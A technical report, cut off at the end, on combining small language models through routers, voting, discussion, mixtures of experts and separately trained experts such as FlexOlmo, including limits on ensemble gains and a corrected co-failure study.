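# Combining small language models: routing, coordination and safety

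## What it means to combine small language models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. The best-known models run in datacentres, on hardware that few organisations could buy. Small language models can run on a laptop or even a phone but usually perform less well, and researchers have looked for ways to combine several of them so that they do better together than any one does alone.

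The models in such a system are its *member models*. A hospital might have one member tuned on medical text, another tuned on program code and a general-purpose one for everything else. To produce a single answer, the system could use a rule to choose among the members, have them vote, have them exchange drafts, or merge their networks. These methods differ a good deal in the resources they need and how they fail.

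### How small is small

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (Shirali, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) found published upper limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), as well as definitions based only on whether the model runs at a practical speed on consumer hardware. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers one user quickly enough to be useful. As of 2025, that covered most models below 10 billion parameters. *Less Is More* (2026), on building a model into a mobile app, sets the limit at 3 billion but gives Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini, which has 3.8 billion, as an example.

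Here a *small language model* is one that can run on modest hardware, usually with up to about 10 billion parameters. Some studies apply the term to models with 27 billion or more, and their results may not hold for models that fit on a phone.

Memory strictly limits how many models a phone can hold. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026) puts a phone's working memory at 6 to 12 gigabytes. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 14 gigabytes before it processes any text. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces that to 3.5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. A phone may therefore hold one such model, but is unlikely to hold five. A desktop computer with a good graphics card has more memory, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly distinguishes consumer hardware, where individuals can both fine-tune and run small models, from phones and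 other edge devices, which mostly just run them.

### Why run several

The usual argument for combining small models is that they use fewer resources. According to the NVIDIA paper, serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. A system can therefore use several small models and still save resources, but at the lower figure, sending every question to ten of them uses up the whole saving. The figures compare models by size and don't show that a small model's answers are as good as a large one's.

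Small models are also quick to specialise. According to the same paper, fine-tuning (further training on a chosen kind of text) takes a few hours of graphics-processor time, so an organisation can keep a separate model for each recurring job. A model on the premises can also process sensitive text without sending it to a cloud provider, and it keeps working when the network fails. Many systems still keep a large model in reserve. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) lists performance, cost, privacy between cloud and device, and trustworthiness as the aims of pairing the two.

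Adding more models to a combination does not always improve it. Shirali and colleagues used motion and door sensors to infer what a person living alone was doing, such as cooking or sleeping. A 32-billion-parameter model made the final decision. It did worse on every measure when they also gave it the guesses of three general-purpose models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which were doing the same job less capably. It gave the best results of the eleven set-ups when they instead gave it the judgements of two specialists, each an 8-billion-parameter model with instructions for telling apart activities that earlier versions had confused. However, the test used only about a day and a half of data from one home, and the researchers designed the specialists after seeing where earlier versions failed, which makes the specialists look somewhat better than they are.

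### Four places to combine

Researchers classify the methods in different ways. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) groups them by whether the combining happens before, during or after the models generate text. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a software library with 26 methods of combination, groups them by what passes between the models, which can be the query alone, text, token probabilities or parameters. Grouping them by where the combining happens is most useful for a reader who wants to know what can go wrong.

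Language models can be combined **in the weights**, also called parameters. A *mixture of experts* is a single network in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. Other methods average the weights of trained models. Both approaches need full access to the weights, and averaging often requires the models to have the same architecture.

Models can be combined **before answering** by a *router*, a component outside the models that reads the query and picks one whole model to answer it. The other models don't run. Builders give the router written descriptions of what each model is good at or, more often, train it on the models' test scores. A *cascade* also aims to limit use of the expensive model, but it runs a cheap model first and calls a stronger one only if the first answer looks doubtful.

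**After answering**, the system has several complete answers and must choose one. The simplest method is a majority vote, but Feng and colleagues point out that this works only when there is a definite answer to count. It cannot choose between essays, for example. A selector can instead look for signs of reliability, such as *self-consistency*, which is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. SLM-MUX, a selection method for small models, uses self-consistency.

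Finally, the members can work on one another's text **during answering**. In *discussion-based coordination*, models read, criticise or merge one another's answers before the system gives a final one. In a typical debate, the models first answer independently, then read the others' answers and revise their own over a few rounds, and one model writes a summary. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (2025) describes text exchange as easy to build and inspect, but notes that errors spread from one model to the next and every round takes more computation. *Less Is More* describes another problem with small models, which may wrap structured data in stray formatting, translate its field names or break off midway. Any of these errors can prevent the program from passing the text on.

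The terminology is inconsistent. By combining "during inference", Chen and colleagues mostly mean mixing the models' output token by token or a few words at a time. They classify discussion between models with assigned roles separately, as "collaboration". Averaging next-token probabilities requires a shared token vocabulary or a way to translate between vocabularies.

The table lists what each arrangement usually requires. Its last column assumes three members and, for discussion, two rounds of revision followed by a summary.

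| Where models combine | What the builder needs | Same architecture? | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Access to all parameters, often further training | Usually | One, to the joint network |
| Before answering: router | Access to each model's answers, plus test scores or descriptions | No | One, plus the router |
| After answering: vote or selection | Answers that can be compared; definite ones for a vote | No | Three, or more if each model answers repeatedly |
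| During answering: discussion | Models that can make use of one another's text | No | Ten |

### Inside a mixture of experts

The vocabulary used for a mixture of experts can be misleading. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward block with *n* parallel ones, called *experts*, and adds a *gate*, a small component that picks experts for each token. Many papers call the gate a router, but here "router" always means the component outside the models that picks a whole model for a whole query.

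Each such layer receives a token as a list of numbers, *x*. The calculation has four steps, taken from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017). This description omits the random noise that Shazeer and colleagues add to the scores during training.

1. **Scores.** The gate multiplies *x* by a table of learned weights *W*, which gives one score per expert: h = x · W.
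2. **Top-k choice.** It keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to minus infinity.
3. **Softmax.** It turns the kept scores into positive weights that add up to 1: gᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ). Since exp(−∞) is zero, every other expert gets weight zero.
4. **Weighted sum.** The layer's output is y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert *i*. Experts with weight zero need not run at all.

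Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2, and the gate computes scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token. The gate keeps 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 10.11, so the weights are 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27. The output is y = 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x), and the other two experts do not run for this token. Without the top-k step, the softmax would have given the four experts weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and all four would have had to run, even though two would have had little weight in the output. The next token may well go to a different pair of experts, and so may the same token in the next layer.

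Without correction, a gate tends to keep choosing the same few experts. Those experts receive more training and improve, so the gate sends them even more tokens. To counter this, Shazeer and colleagues add up each expert's gate weights over a batch of training examples and penalise the network when the totals are uneven.

The mixture-of-experts idea dates from 1991, when Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained a system of separate networks that divided a vowel-recognition task among themselves. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues applied the sparse form, which runs only a few experts per token, to language models. They raised the total number of experts to 4,096 but kept only four active per token, so the computation per token stayed about constant. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by 24% on the test set. Although this design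 saves computation, the device must still store every expert or fetch it when needed, which is awkward on a phone.

These experts are not small language models, because an expert only turns one list of numbers into another. It has no vocabulary and cannot answer a question on its own. In the 2017 comparison, each expert had about a million parameters. Engineers train all the experts and the gate together, so each works only with the rest. The name of Mixtral 8x7B, a well-known mixture released in December 2023, wrongly suggests eight separate models of 7 billion parameters each. It has only 46.7 billion parameters in total, because the experts share the attention blocks and everything else outside the feed-forward part.

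Individual experts do not usually specialise in a subject either. *RouterInterp* (2026) recounts a 2024 study of Mixtral that compared the tokens each expert received across different kinds of text and found little systematic difference; the gate seemed to follow syntax more closely than topic. Later work finds narrower specialisations. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) identifies experts that respond mainly to code for the visible part of web pages, rather than to code in general. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts for word endings, conjunctions and formatting, and a few that come close to covering a subject, such as one for patents and legal documents. An owner who wanted to remove "the medical expert" from an ordinary mixture would probably not find one. FlexOlmo, which trains experts separately and joins them afterwards, was designed to make that kind of removal possible.

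### What "federation" means

*Model federation* has no settled meaning. Here it means a system of separately trained models, often with different owners, any of which can be removed. If a hospital withdraws its medical model, the other models keep working and no part of the withdrawn model remains in the system.

*Federated learning* has a similar name but produces a single model. As Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, each device computes changes to a shared model from its own data and sends only those changes to a central server, which combines them. Google's Gboard keyboard works this way. Whoever organised the training typically holds the resulting model. Perry and colleagues stress that a contributor cannot easily withdraw later, because there is no simple way to remove their contribution from a trained model. *Federate the Router*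 (2026) combines the two ideas by applying federated learning to the router alone, so that organisations that have each tested only a few models on their own queries can jointly learn which model suits which query.

Other uses of the term are closer to the one in this report. *AI4EOSC* (2025) describes a European research platform on which each provider runs its own language models and the platform offers them all at a single address, though the address does not by itself determine which model should answer. The term is older in systems engineering, where it has nothing to do with language models. *Modeling in the Design Multiverse* (2025) adopts an ISO standard's principle of leaving design models unchanged and independent, and recording the links between them in an additional model.

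*Federation of Experts*, by Abdurrahman, Deng and colleagues at Stanford (May 2026), describes a single network, though of the related designs it is the most easily mistaken for a combination of models. It aims to reduce the traffic between graphics processors when one large mixture of experts runs across many of them. The design divides the experts in each layer into groups, keeps each group on its own processors, and makes every token choose a few experts from every group, so that less data crosses the slow connections between machines. A full pass through the network was up to 5.2 times faster, with comparable quality. Every group contributes to every token at every layer, so removing any group would break the model.

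### Terms for judging a combination

The baseline a combination must beat is the *best single model*, the member with the highest average score. A combination that answers 80% of test questions correctly is a success only if its best member scores lower on the same questions. Beating the average member proves little, since a user could get the same gain by using only the best one. In Feng and colleagues' tests on pools of three models, combinations improved on uncombined models in 61.0% of settings.

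*Oracle accuracy* is the share of questions that at least one model in a pool answers correctly, and it is the upper limit for any method that chooses among the models' answers. The *co-failure rate* is the share that every model gets wrong. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) tested fourteen models, many of them large commercial ones, on 294 questions, and counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in two separate runs. The best single model answered 245 questions correctly (83.3%). At least one other model answered each of another 29 correctly, so oracle accuracy was 274 of 294 (93.2%). All fourteen failed on the remaining 20, a co-failure rate of 6.8%. In this pool, choosing perfectly among the models' answers could improve on the best single model by at most about ten percentage points.

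The gap between the best single model and the oracle is often larger. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) measured gaps of 11.4 to 37.2 points on five benchmarks. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that no single model led in every subject and that existing routers performed well below the oracle.

Oracle accuracy can overstate what a selector could achieve, because it includes lucky guesses. If three models guess at random on questions with four options, each scores 25%, but at least one of them is right 58% of the time, and no selector could exploit that. *The Routing Plateau* tested for this on one benchmark by collecting ten answers per question from each model and counting a model as correct only when most of its answers were. The oracle accuracy stayed close to the original 82.7%, so luck explains little of the gap on that benchmark.

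A combined system has to decline harmful requests as well as give correct answers. *Refusal* is a model's trained behaviour of declining harmful requests, and *over-refusal* is declining harmless ones. Members can differ in both, so a router that chooses by skill alone may send a dangerous chemistry question to the member that is best at chemistry, regardless of its refusal training. Discussion between members can also interfere with refusal. Feng and colleagues found that rounds of mutual revision worked well on mathematics and reasoning but had trouble with CocoNot, a test of whether models decline what they should.

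A system may also do well in testing but fail under *distribution shift*, when the requests it receives in use differ in kind from those it was tuned on. For example, if a router tuned on English questions starts to receive questions in a *low-resource language*, one with little text available for training, the scores it learned from may no longer reflect how well each member model performs.

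## Mathematical limits on what a combination can gain

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter picks the right one with probability *p*, and the voters err independently, meaning one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. If *p* is above one half, adding voters (keeping the number odd, to avoid ties) raises the chance that the majority is right, and that chance approaches certainty. If *p* is below one half, adding voters lowers it.

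If three voters are each right with probability p, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. For p = 0.8 this is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, and with five voters it rises to 0.942. By this calculation, three small models that each answer 80% of questions correctly could together match a model that answers 90% correctly, which explains much of the appeal of voting.

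*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that when a question has many possible answers, the right one can get the most votes even if each model is right less than half the time, as long as the wrong answers scatter. If four models out of ten give the right number and the other six give six different wrong numbers, the right number wins.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

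The loss can be expressed as an effective number of voters. If every pair of *N* models has an error correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the vote share varies as much as it would with N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. Nine models with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent voters, and adding more models with that correlation never raises the number above two. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a mean error correlation of 0.77 among three large commercial models that forecast the answers to 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, averaging the three models' forecasts is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied panels of models that grade other models' work and found that the best judge alone outperformed the panel, because weaker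 judges that made much the same errors outvoted it.

Much of this correlation may come from some questions being harder than others. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working study, compared models on 27,842 test items. The median agreement between models, beyond what chance would produce, was 0.498. After an adjustment for the difficulty of each item, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. The models' failures also clustered in ways almost unrelated to which company made them, so buying from several vendors does not guarantee independent errors. The cause of the correlation makes little difference to a vote, because adding more members of the same kind will not help on a question so hard that most members give the same wrong answer.

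### A ceiling on any system that picks an answer

Another limit needs no assumption about independence. Write β for the co-failure rate and *a* for the accuracy of the best single model.

1. On a share β of the questions, every member's answer is wrong.
2. A router, a cascade or a vote returns one of the members' answers, so on those questions its answer is wrong too.
3. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 − β.
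4. Its gain over the best single model cannot exceed (1 − β) − a, which is the same as (1 − a) − β: the best model's error rate minus the co-failure rate.

In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so β was 1.6%. The best model's error rate was 9.5%, so no method of choosing among the 15 answers could have beaten it by more than 7.9 points. The majority vote scored 6.2 points below the best model.

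Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, credits the ceiling to older work on combining classifiers and proposes a use for it. Before building a router, an organisation can grade its models once on the same set of questions and count the questions that every model got wrong. That count limits what any router could add, and obtaining it requires no training.

The count applies only to the pool that produced it. Adding a member can lower β or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A very low co-failure rate in a large pool therefore doesn't mean that three small models picked from it to run on a laptop will also have a low rate.

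The ceiling does not apply to systems that write a new answer from several drafts. If three models solve a long problem and each makes one mistake in a different part, all three final answers may be wrong, but a fourth model that reads the drafts could combine the correct parts and reach the right answer. Averaging can have the same effect. If the true value is 100, guesses of 90 and 110 are both wrong, but their mean is right. Step 2 fails in these cases because the system returns an answer that no member proposed. It also fails for a mixture of experts and for averaged weights, because they have no separate members' answers to choose from.

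When models debate, revising their answers after reading one another's, the ceiling holds for the last round of answers but not for the first drafts, because a model may reach the right answer during the exchange. The subtitle of Chen's paper extends the ceiling to "mixture-of-agents", a design in which models usually write new answers from others' drafts, but the proof covers only systems that return a member's answer. A system to which the ceiling doesn't apply isn't necessarily better, since a model that rewrites drafts can also make a correct one wrong.

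### Why pairwise correlation cannot reveal the co-failure rate

Researchers usually report how strongly errors correlate between pairs of models. Together with the models' error rates, these correlations are enough to calculate β for two models but not for three or more, as an example adapted from Chen's proof shows.

Suppose a pool has three models that answer yes-or-no questions. Each is wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent, so any two are both wrong on a quarter of the questions. Three quite different pools fit this description. The errors of all three models may be fully independent, or the number of models wrong on each question may always be even (zero or two) or always odd (one or three).

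| Pattern of errors | How many models are wrong, and how often | Co-failure rate | Ceiling | Majority vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None 1/8, one 3/8, two 3/8, three 1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| Always even | None 1/4, two 3/4 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Always odd | One 3/4, three 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The majority is right when at most one model is wrong, so the last column follows from the second. In the "always even" pool, for instance, the majority is right only on the quarter of questions where no model is wrong.

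All three pools have the same pairwise statistics. Every correlation is zero, and the formula above gives each pool an effective size of exactly three voters. But the co-failure rate ranges from 0 to 1/4 and the accuracy of the vote from 1/4 to 3/4, and the pool with the highest ceiling has the least accurate vote. Pairwise figures put an upper limit on the co-failure rate, since all the models can't fail together more often than any two of them do, but in a large pool that limit may be far above the true rate.

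Calculating co-failure from correlation requires an assumption about how errors arise. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) assumes that each question has a difficulty common to all models, that each model adds its own noise, and that both follow a bell curve. Under these assumptions, as the pool grows, the error rate of a majority vote falls towards, but never below, Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ). Here α is each model's error rate, ρ is the correlation between the models' underlying scores, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is Φ(−1.19), so a majority vote can reduce the error rate from 20% to about 12% at best.

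Under that assumption, the co-failure rate still shrinks towards zero as the pool grows, because with enough models at least one is likely to be right by chance. Chen considers a different assumption, in which every model fails on a fixed share π of questions and errors on the rest are independent with rate α₀. The co-failure rate for *m* models is then β = π + (1 − π)α₀ᵐ, which never falls below π. With π = 0.05 and α₀ = 0.2, three models fail together on 5.8% of questions and ten on 5.0%. A builder cannot determine from pairwise correlation alone which assumption is closer to the truth, so Chen directly counted the questions that every model got wrong.

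### Sixty-seven models, before and after an audit

The June 2026 version of Chen's study collected answers from 67 models by 21 providers, ranging from the most expensive commercial models to small open ones with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its main evidence came from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with short written answers. All 67 models answered 330 of these problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of the 330, a co-failure rate of 0.052. The bell-curve assumption, fitted to the measured correlations, predicted a rate of only 0.021. Chen concluded that on open-ended tasks the models shared blind spots that correlation did not reveal.

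In September 2026 Chen withdrew that finding on the project's web page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026). An audit had traced the results on all 17 questions to evaluation errors. Sixteen had grading defects, such as a reference answer of "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no response could match, and the seventeenth involved a truncated answer. The corrected count is 0 of 330.

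The best single model's accuracy also rose, from 0.836 to 0.988. On 330 questions that is an increase from 276 correct answers to 326, so the faulty evaluation had affected far more than the 17 questions. Although the ceiling rose, the estimated room for improvement shrank from 0.164 − 0.052 = 0.112 in the June figures to 0.012 in the corrected ones. About nine tenths of the gain that a perfect selector seemed to offer came from bad evaluation.

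The audit overturned other results too.

| Test | Questions every model failed, June | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard (harder mathematics) | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science), free response | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

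The programming result depended on problems with several correct outputs, and it disappeared once Chen used checkers that accept them all. Chen had made the free-response science test by removing the options from multiple-choice questions, and most of the ten questions that every model got wrong could not be answered without the options. Of the 54 questions that still made sense, there were none that every model got wrong, although there were four under the strictest marking rule, which required all five grading models to accept an answer. In June, Chen had used this test to argue that open-ended questions cause models to fail on the same questions, but the corrected counts do not support this. Raters also judged the one remaining MMLU-Pro question ambiguous.

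The proofs don't depend on these data, so the ceiling and the argument about pairwise correlation still hold. But the claim that the strongest models increasingly fail together on open-ended work is no longer supported. The 26 June version of the paper still has the old figures, including the 0.052 in its abstract. Chen's September page attributes the audited figures to "the paper", which implies a revised manuscript, so it matters which version a citation refers to.

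Chen's correction does not restate the comparison of mixed pools with a single model, so that comparison is less certain. In June Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and found that an unweighted vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro, because weaker members outvoted the strong one. On an easier mix of tests the loss was 2 points, but that mix included MATH-500 and may have been affected by the same faulty marks. When the members had similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. This gain appeared in all 60 data splits that Chen tried, but it came from one group of six models, and another way of combining the answers gave a smaller gain that chance could explain. It remains plausible that models with similar skill and different weaknesses are worth combining, but this study supports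 the idea only weakly.

A grading error can look like a shared blind spot, because a wrong reference answer makes every model fail the question. The more models there are in the pool, the more likely it is that a question they all fail is faulty. Such faults are common. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. Anyone who measures a co-failure rate should read the questions that every model failed before drawing conclusions from them.

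### What 330 questions can certify

A count of zero on 330 questions does not prove that the true rate is zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. At the 95% level, its lower end is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time.

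For 17 of 330, the interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. For 0 of 330, it runs from 0 to about 1.1%, where the upper end solves (1 − β)³³⁰ = 0.025. The two ranges do not overlap. The interval accounts for chance in which questions the tester drew, but it is calculated as if every answer was marked correctly, so marking errors can produce a narrow range that excludes the true value.

Chen's test for builders uses the lower end because it must allow for the highest ceiling consistent with the data. Here that ceiling is 1, so only the best model's error rate limits the gain. That model missed 4 of 330 questions, or 1.2%, but Chen had picked it as the best of 67 on those same questions, and a model picked this way usually scores above its true accuracy. Chen therefore uses a stricter limit that holds for all 67 models at once, under which the best model's true accuracy could be as low as 0.952. The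 gain could then be as large as 4.8 points, four times the estimate of 1.2. If Chen had chosen the model in advance, the same four errors would have allowed a gain of up to about 3 points.

The result is also specific to competition mathematics. To decide whether a router is worth building, a hospital would need a graded sample of its own queries, and a few hundred might not be enough.

### A high ceiling does not show which member to trust

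Lucky guesses inflate oracle accuracy most in a large pool. For each of the 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions in the June data, at least one of 52 models was right, while the best single model scored 84.6%. But with 52 models, random guessing would almost certainly produce at least one right answer to each question. The free-response result is better evidence of real knowledge in the pool, because those models had no options to guess from.

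Even when a member knows the answer, the system needs some sign of which member that is. Agreement among members is the obvious one. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how far a user could rely on it if errors were independent. Three advisers with 80% accuracy would all be wrong on only 0.8% of yes-or-no questions, and their unanimous answers would be right 98.5% of the time. With 14 advisers at 70%, the majority would be right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits eight to six. Shared errors can make unanimous wrong answers more frequent, and a user can't distinguish them from unanimous right ones by the votes alone.

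In the pools of three models, a sensible-looking rule can get every question right or every question wrong. The rule accepts unanimous answers and otherwise sides with the lone dissenter. It is always right where errors come only in even numbers, because unanimous answers are then correct and, when the vote splits, so is the dissenter. Where errors come only in odd numbers, the same rule is always wrong. A builder can tell these pools apart only by grading all the members on the same questions, and even then the pattern may not hold for new ones. Benchmark tests of routers and controlled comparisons of voting and selection are meant to check whether it does.

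## Training experiments that build one model from separately trained experts

The ceiling on systems that pick among answers does not apply to a mixture of experts. But engineers normally train its experts and gate together on one pool of data, so hospitals that are not allowed to share records, for example, cannot build one this way. Since 2022 researchers have tried to train the parts separately and join them afterwards. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), Shi, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, also aimed to let each owner remove its part later.

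### Copy, train and join

*Branch-Train-Merge*, from 2022, starts with one trained model, the seed.

1. Copy the seed once for each subject.
2. Train each copy further on text from its own subject. The copies exchange nothing while they train.
3. To answer a query, run the copies and take a weighted average of the probabilities they compute for each next token.

Each copy computes the probability of the query's text, and a softmax over the logarithms of these probabilities gives the copies' weights for that query. If the logarithms are −10 for a mathematics copy, −11 for a science copy and −14 for a news copy, the weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. A system that keeps only the two copies with the largest weights drops the news copy and rescales the other weights to 0.73 and 0.27. If the mathematics copy then gives the token "triangle" a probability of 0.6 and the science copy gives it 0.2,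 the combined probability is 0.73 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.49.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, describe the third step as averaging the copies' weights, while Shi and colleagues describe it as averaging probabilities and use that version in their comparisons. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026), in *MetaMoE*, point out that averaging probabilities requires more computation for each answer and does not produce a single model that someone could fine-tune later.

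*Branch-Train-MiX*, from 2024, does produce one.

1. Copy the seed and train the copies apart, as before.
2. In each layer, place the copies' feed-forward blocks side by side as experts.
3. Average all the other weights, such as those of the attention blocks, into one shared set. A weight of 0.2 in one copy and 0.4 in another becomes 0.3.
4. Add a gate and train the whole mixture on the combined data from every subject.

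The fourth step trains the gate to match tokens with experts and lets the model's parts adjust to the averaged attention blocks. It also requires someone to hold all the data at once, which the hospitals cannot allow.

### A public model as anchor

FlexOlmo, which Ai2 released in July 2025, avoids the pooled step by limiting what each owner can change. Ai2 first trained a public 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of web text, which took three days on 512 graphics processors. Every owner then follows the same procedure.

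1. Take the public model and, in each layer, put a second copy of the feed-forward block next to the first. This makes a mixture of two identical experts.
2. Freeze the first expert, the attention blocks and everything else that came from the public model.
3. Train the second expert on 50 billion tokens of the owner's data, together with the part of the gate that belongs to it.
4. Hand over the second expert and its part of the gate. The data stays with the owner.

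Each owner trains an expert alongside the same frozen public model. Every expert receives its input from that model's attention blocks, and during training the layer mixes the expert's output with that of the same public expert. Separately trained experts therefore still work with the same attention blocks, which stay identical across owners and don't need to be averaged. In a test with four experts, this coordinated training mattered more than any other part of the design. Without it, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, not far above the public model's 36.9.

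### A gate made of separate rows

A gate's table of weights has one row per expert. Multiplying an expert's row by the token's numbers, *x*, gives that expert's score. Training normally adjusts all the rows at once, but in FlexOlmo each owner makes the row for its own expert.

The owner runs a sample of its documents through an embedder, a ready-made model that turns a document into a list of numbers, and averages the lists. This average is the starting value of the row **r**ᵢ. Training then adjusts the row along with the expert, while the public expert's row stays frozen. Once the owners have finished, stacking the rows gives the complete gate.

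A row made this way has competed only with the public row, never with another owner's. Several owners' rows may therefore give high scores to the same token. To correct for this, Shi and colleagues add a negative number, the bias bᵢ, to each owner's score. An owner's expert outranks the public one only if

**r**ᵢ · x + bᵢ > **r**_pub · x.

Suppose a token scores 1.0 for the public expert, 1.2 for a news expert and 1.5 for a mathematics expert, and each owner's bias is −0.3. The bias lowers the scores to 0.9 for news and 1.2 for mathematics, so only the mathematics expert still scores higher than the public one.

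Removing the bias lowered the average from 46.7 to 45.8, and removing the embedder's starting rows as well lowered it to 44.4. Rows that started from random numbers ended up very similar, which made it harder for the gate to distinguish the experts.

Owners can also agree to a round of gate training after the experts have been joined. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble its private ones, and Ai2 tunes the gate's rows on those documents and on general public text, 5 billion tokens in all. The experts don't change, and nobody else sees an owner's private data.

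FlexOlmo's experts specialise by subject, unlike those in an ordinary mixture, because each trained on one kind of text. The gate tends to send mathematical text to the mathematics expert, but it also often uses the public expert, and the combination of experts changes from layer to layer.

### How well the joined model performs

Shi and colleagues ran two main comparisons. The smaller one combined the public model with experts for mathematics, code and educational text. The larger one used experts from seven owners, adding experts for news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit posts. The two comparisons used different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

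| System | Four experts | Eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 42.4 |
| Best single specialist (mathematics) | 42.5 | 41.8 |
| A language model picks one specialist per query | 40.8 | – |
| Averaged weights, equal shares | 39.6 | – |
| Averaged weights, shares set by the query | 42.2 | – |
| Branch-Train-MiX, final training on public data only | 40.0 | – |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 47.6 |
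| FlexOlmo without gate training | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo with gate training | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| Jointly trained mixture, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | – |
| Jointly trained mixture, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 | – |

FlexOlmo scored higher than every other tested method of joining separately trained models. The Branch-Train-MiX result is weak evidence of how well the original method performs, because Shi and colleagues had to replace its final training on pooled data with training on public data. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference, gives the same scores.

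Comparing FlexOlmo with jointly trained mixtures shows roughly how much keeping the data apart lowers scores. Joint training on the same data scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo, but used twice the computation. With the same computation, joint training scored 46.3 and FlexOlmo 46.7, but this comparison used only 100 questions per task, so the difference may be due to chance.

The paper's abstract gives an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model, but the averages in the table imply 30% for four experts and 24% for eight. About half of the larger model's gain comes from mathematics and programming, where the public model was very weak. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and the programming score rose from 1.1 to 17.2.

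Sorting queries by subject could also have produced much of the gain. In the larger comparison, picking the best single model in hindsight for each of the eleven groups of tests gives an average of 51.8, nearly as high as FlexOlmo's 52.4, and needs only one 7-billion-parameter model per query. Such sorting is difficult in practice. In the smaller comparison, the same calculation gives 46.4, but the language model that chose a specialist for each query reached only 40.8.

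The mixture scored higher than any single model on eight of the eleven groups, so it did more than sort inputs among them. On MMLU, a broad exam, it reached 60.4, against 56.5 for the best single model. It did worse than the relevant specialist in mathematics (48.5 against 53.1), poetry (62.2 against 67.5) and programming (17.2 against 21.0). Gate training raised the overall average but lowered the mathematics score from 52.1 to 48.5, so an owner who cares about one subject might prefer to skip it.

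Ai2 also applied the recipe to a stronger public model that had trained on 4 trillion tokens, adding experts for mathematics and code. The resulting mixture scored 52.8. OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary model that Ai2 had trained from the same starting point with the same amount of further computation, scored 49.8. But the mixture took 2.5 times as much computation to run, so part of its advantage depends on using more computation for every answer.

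### When simple averaging works better

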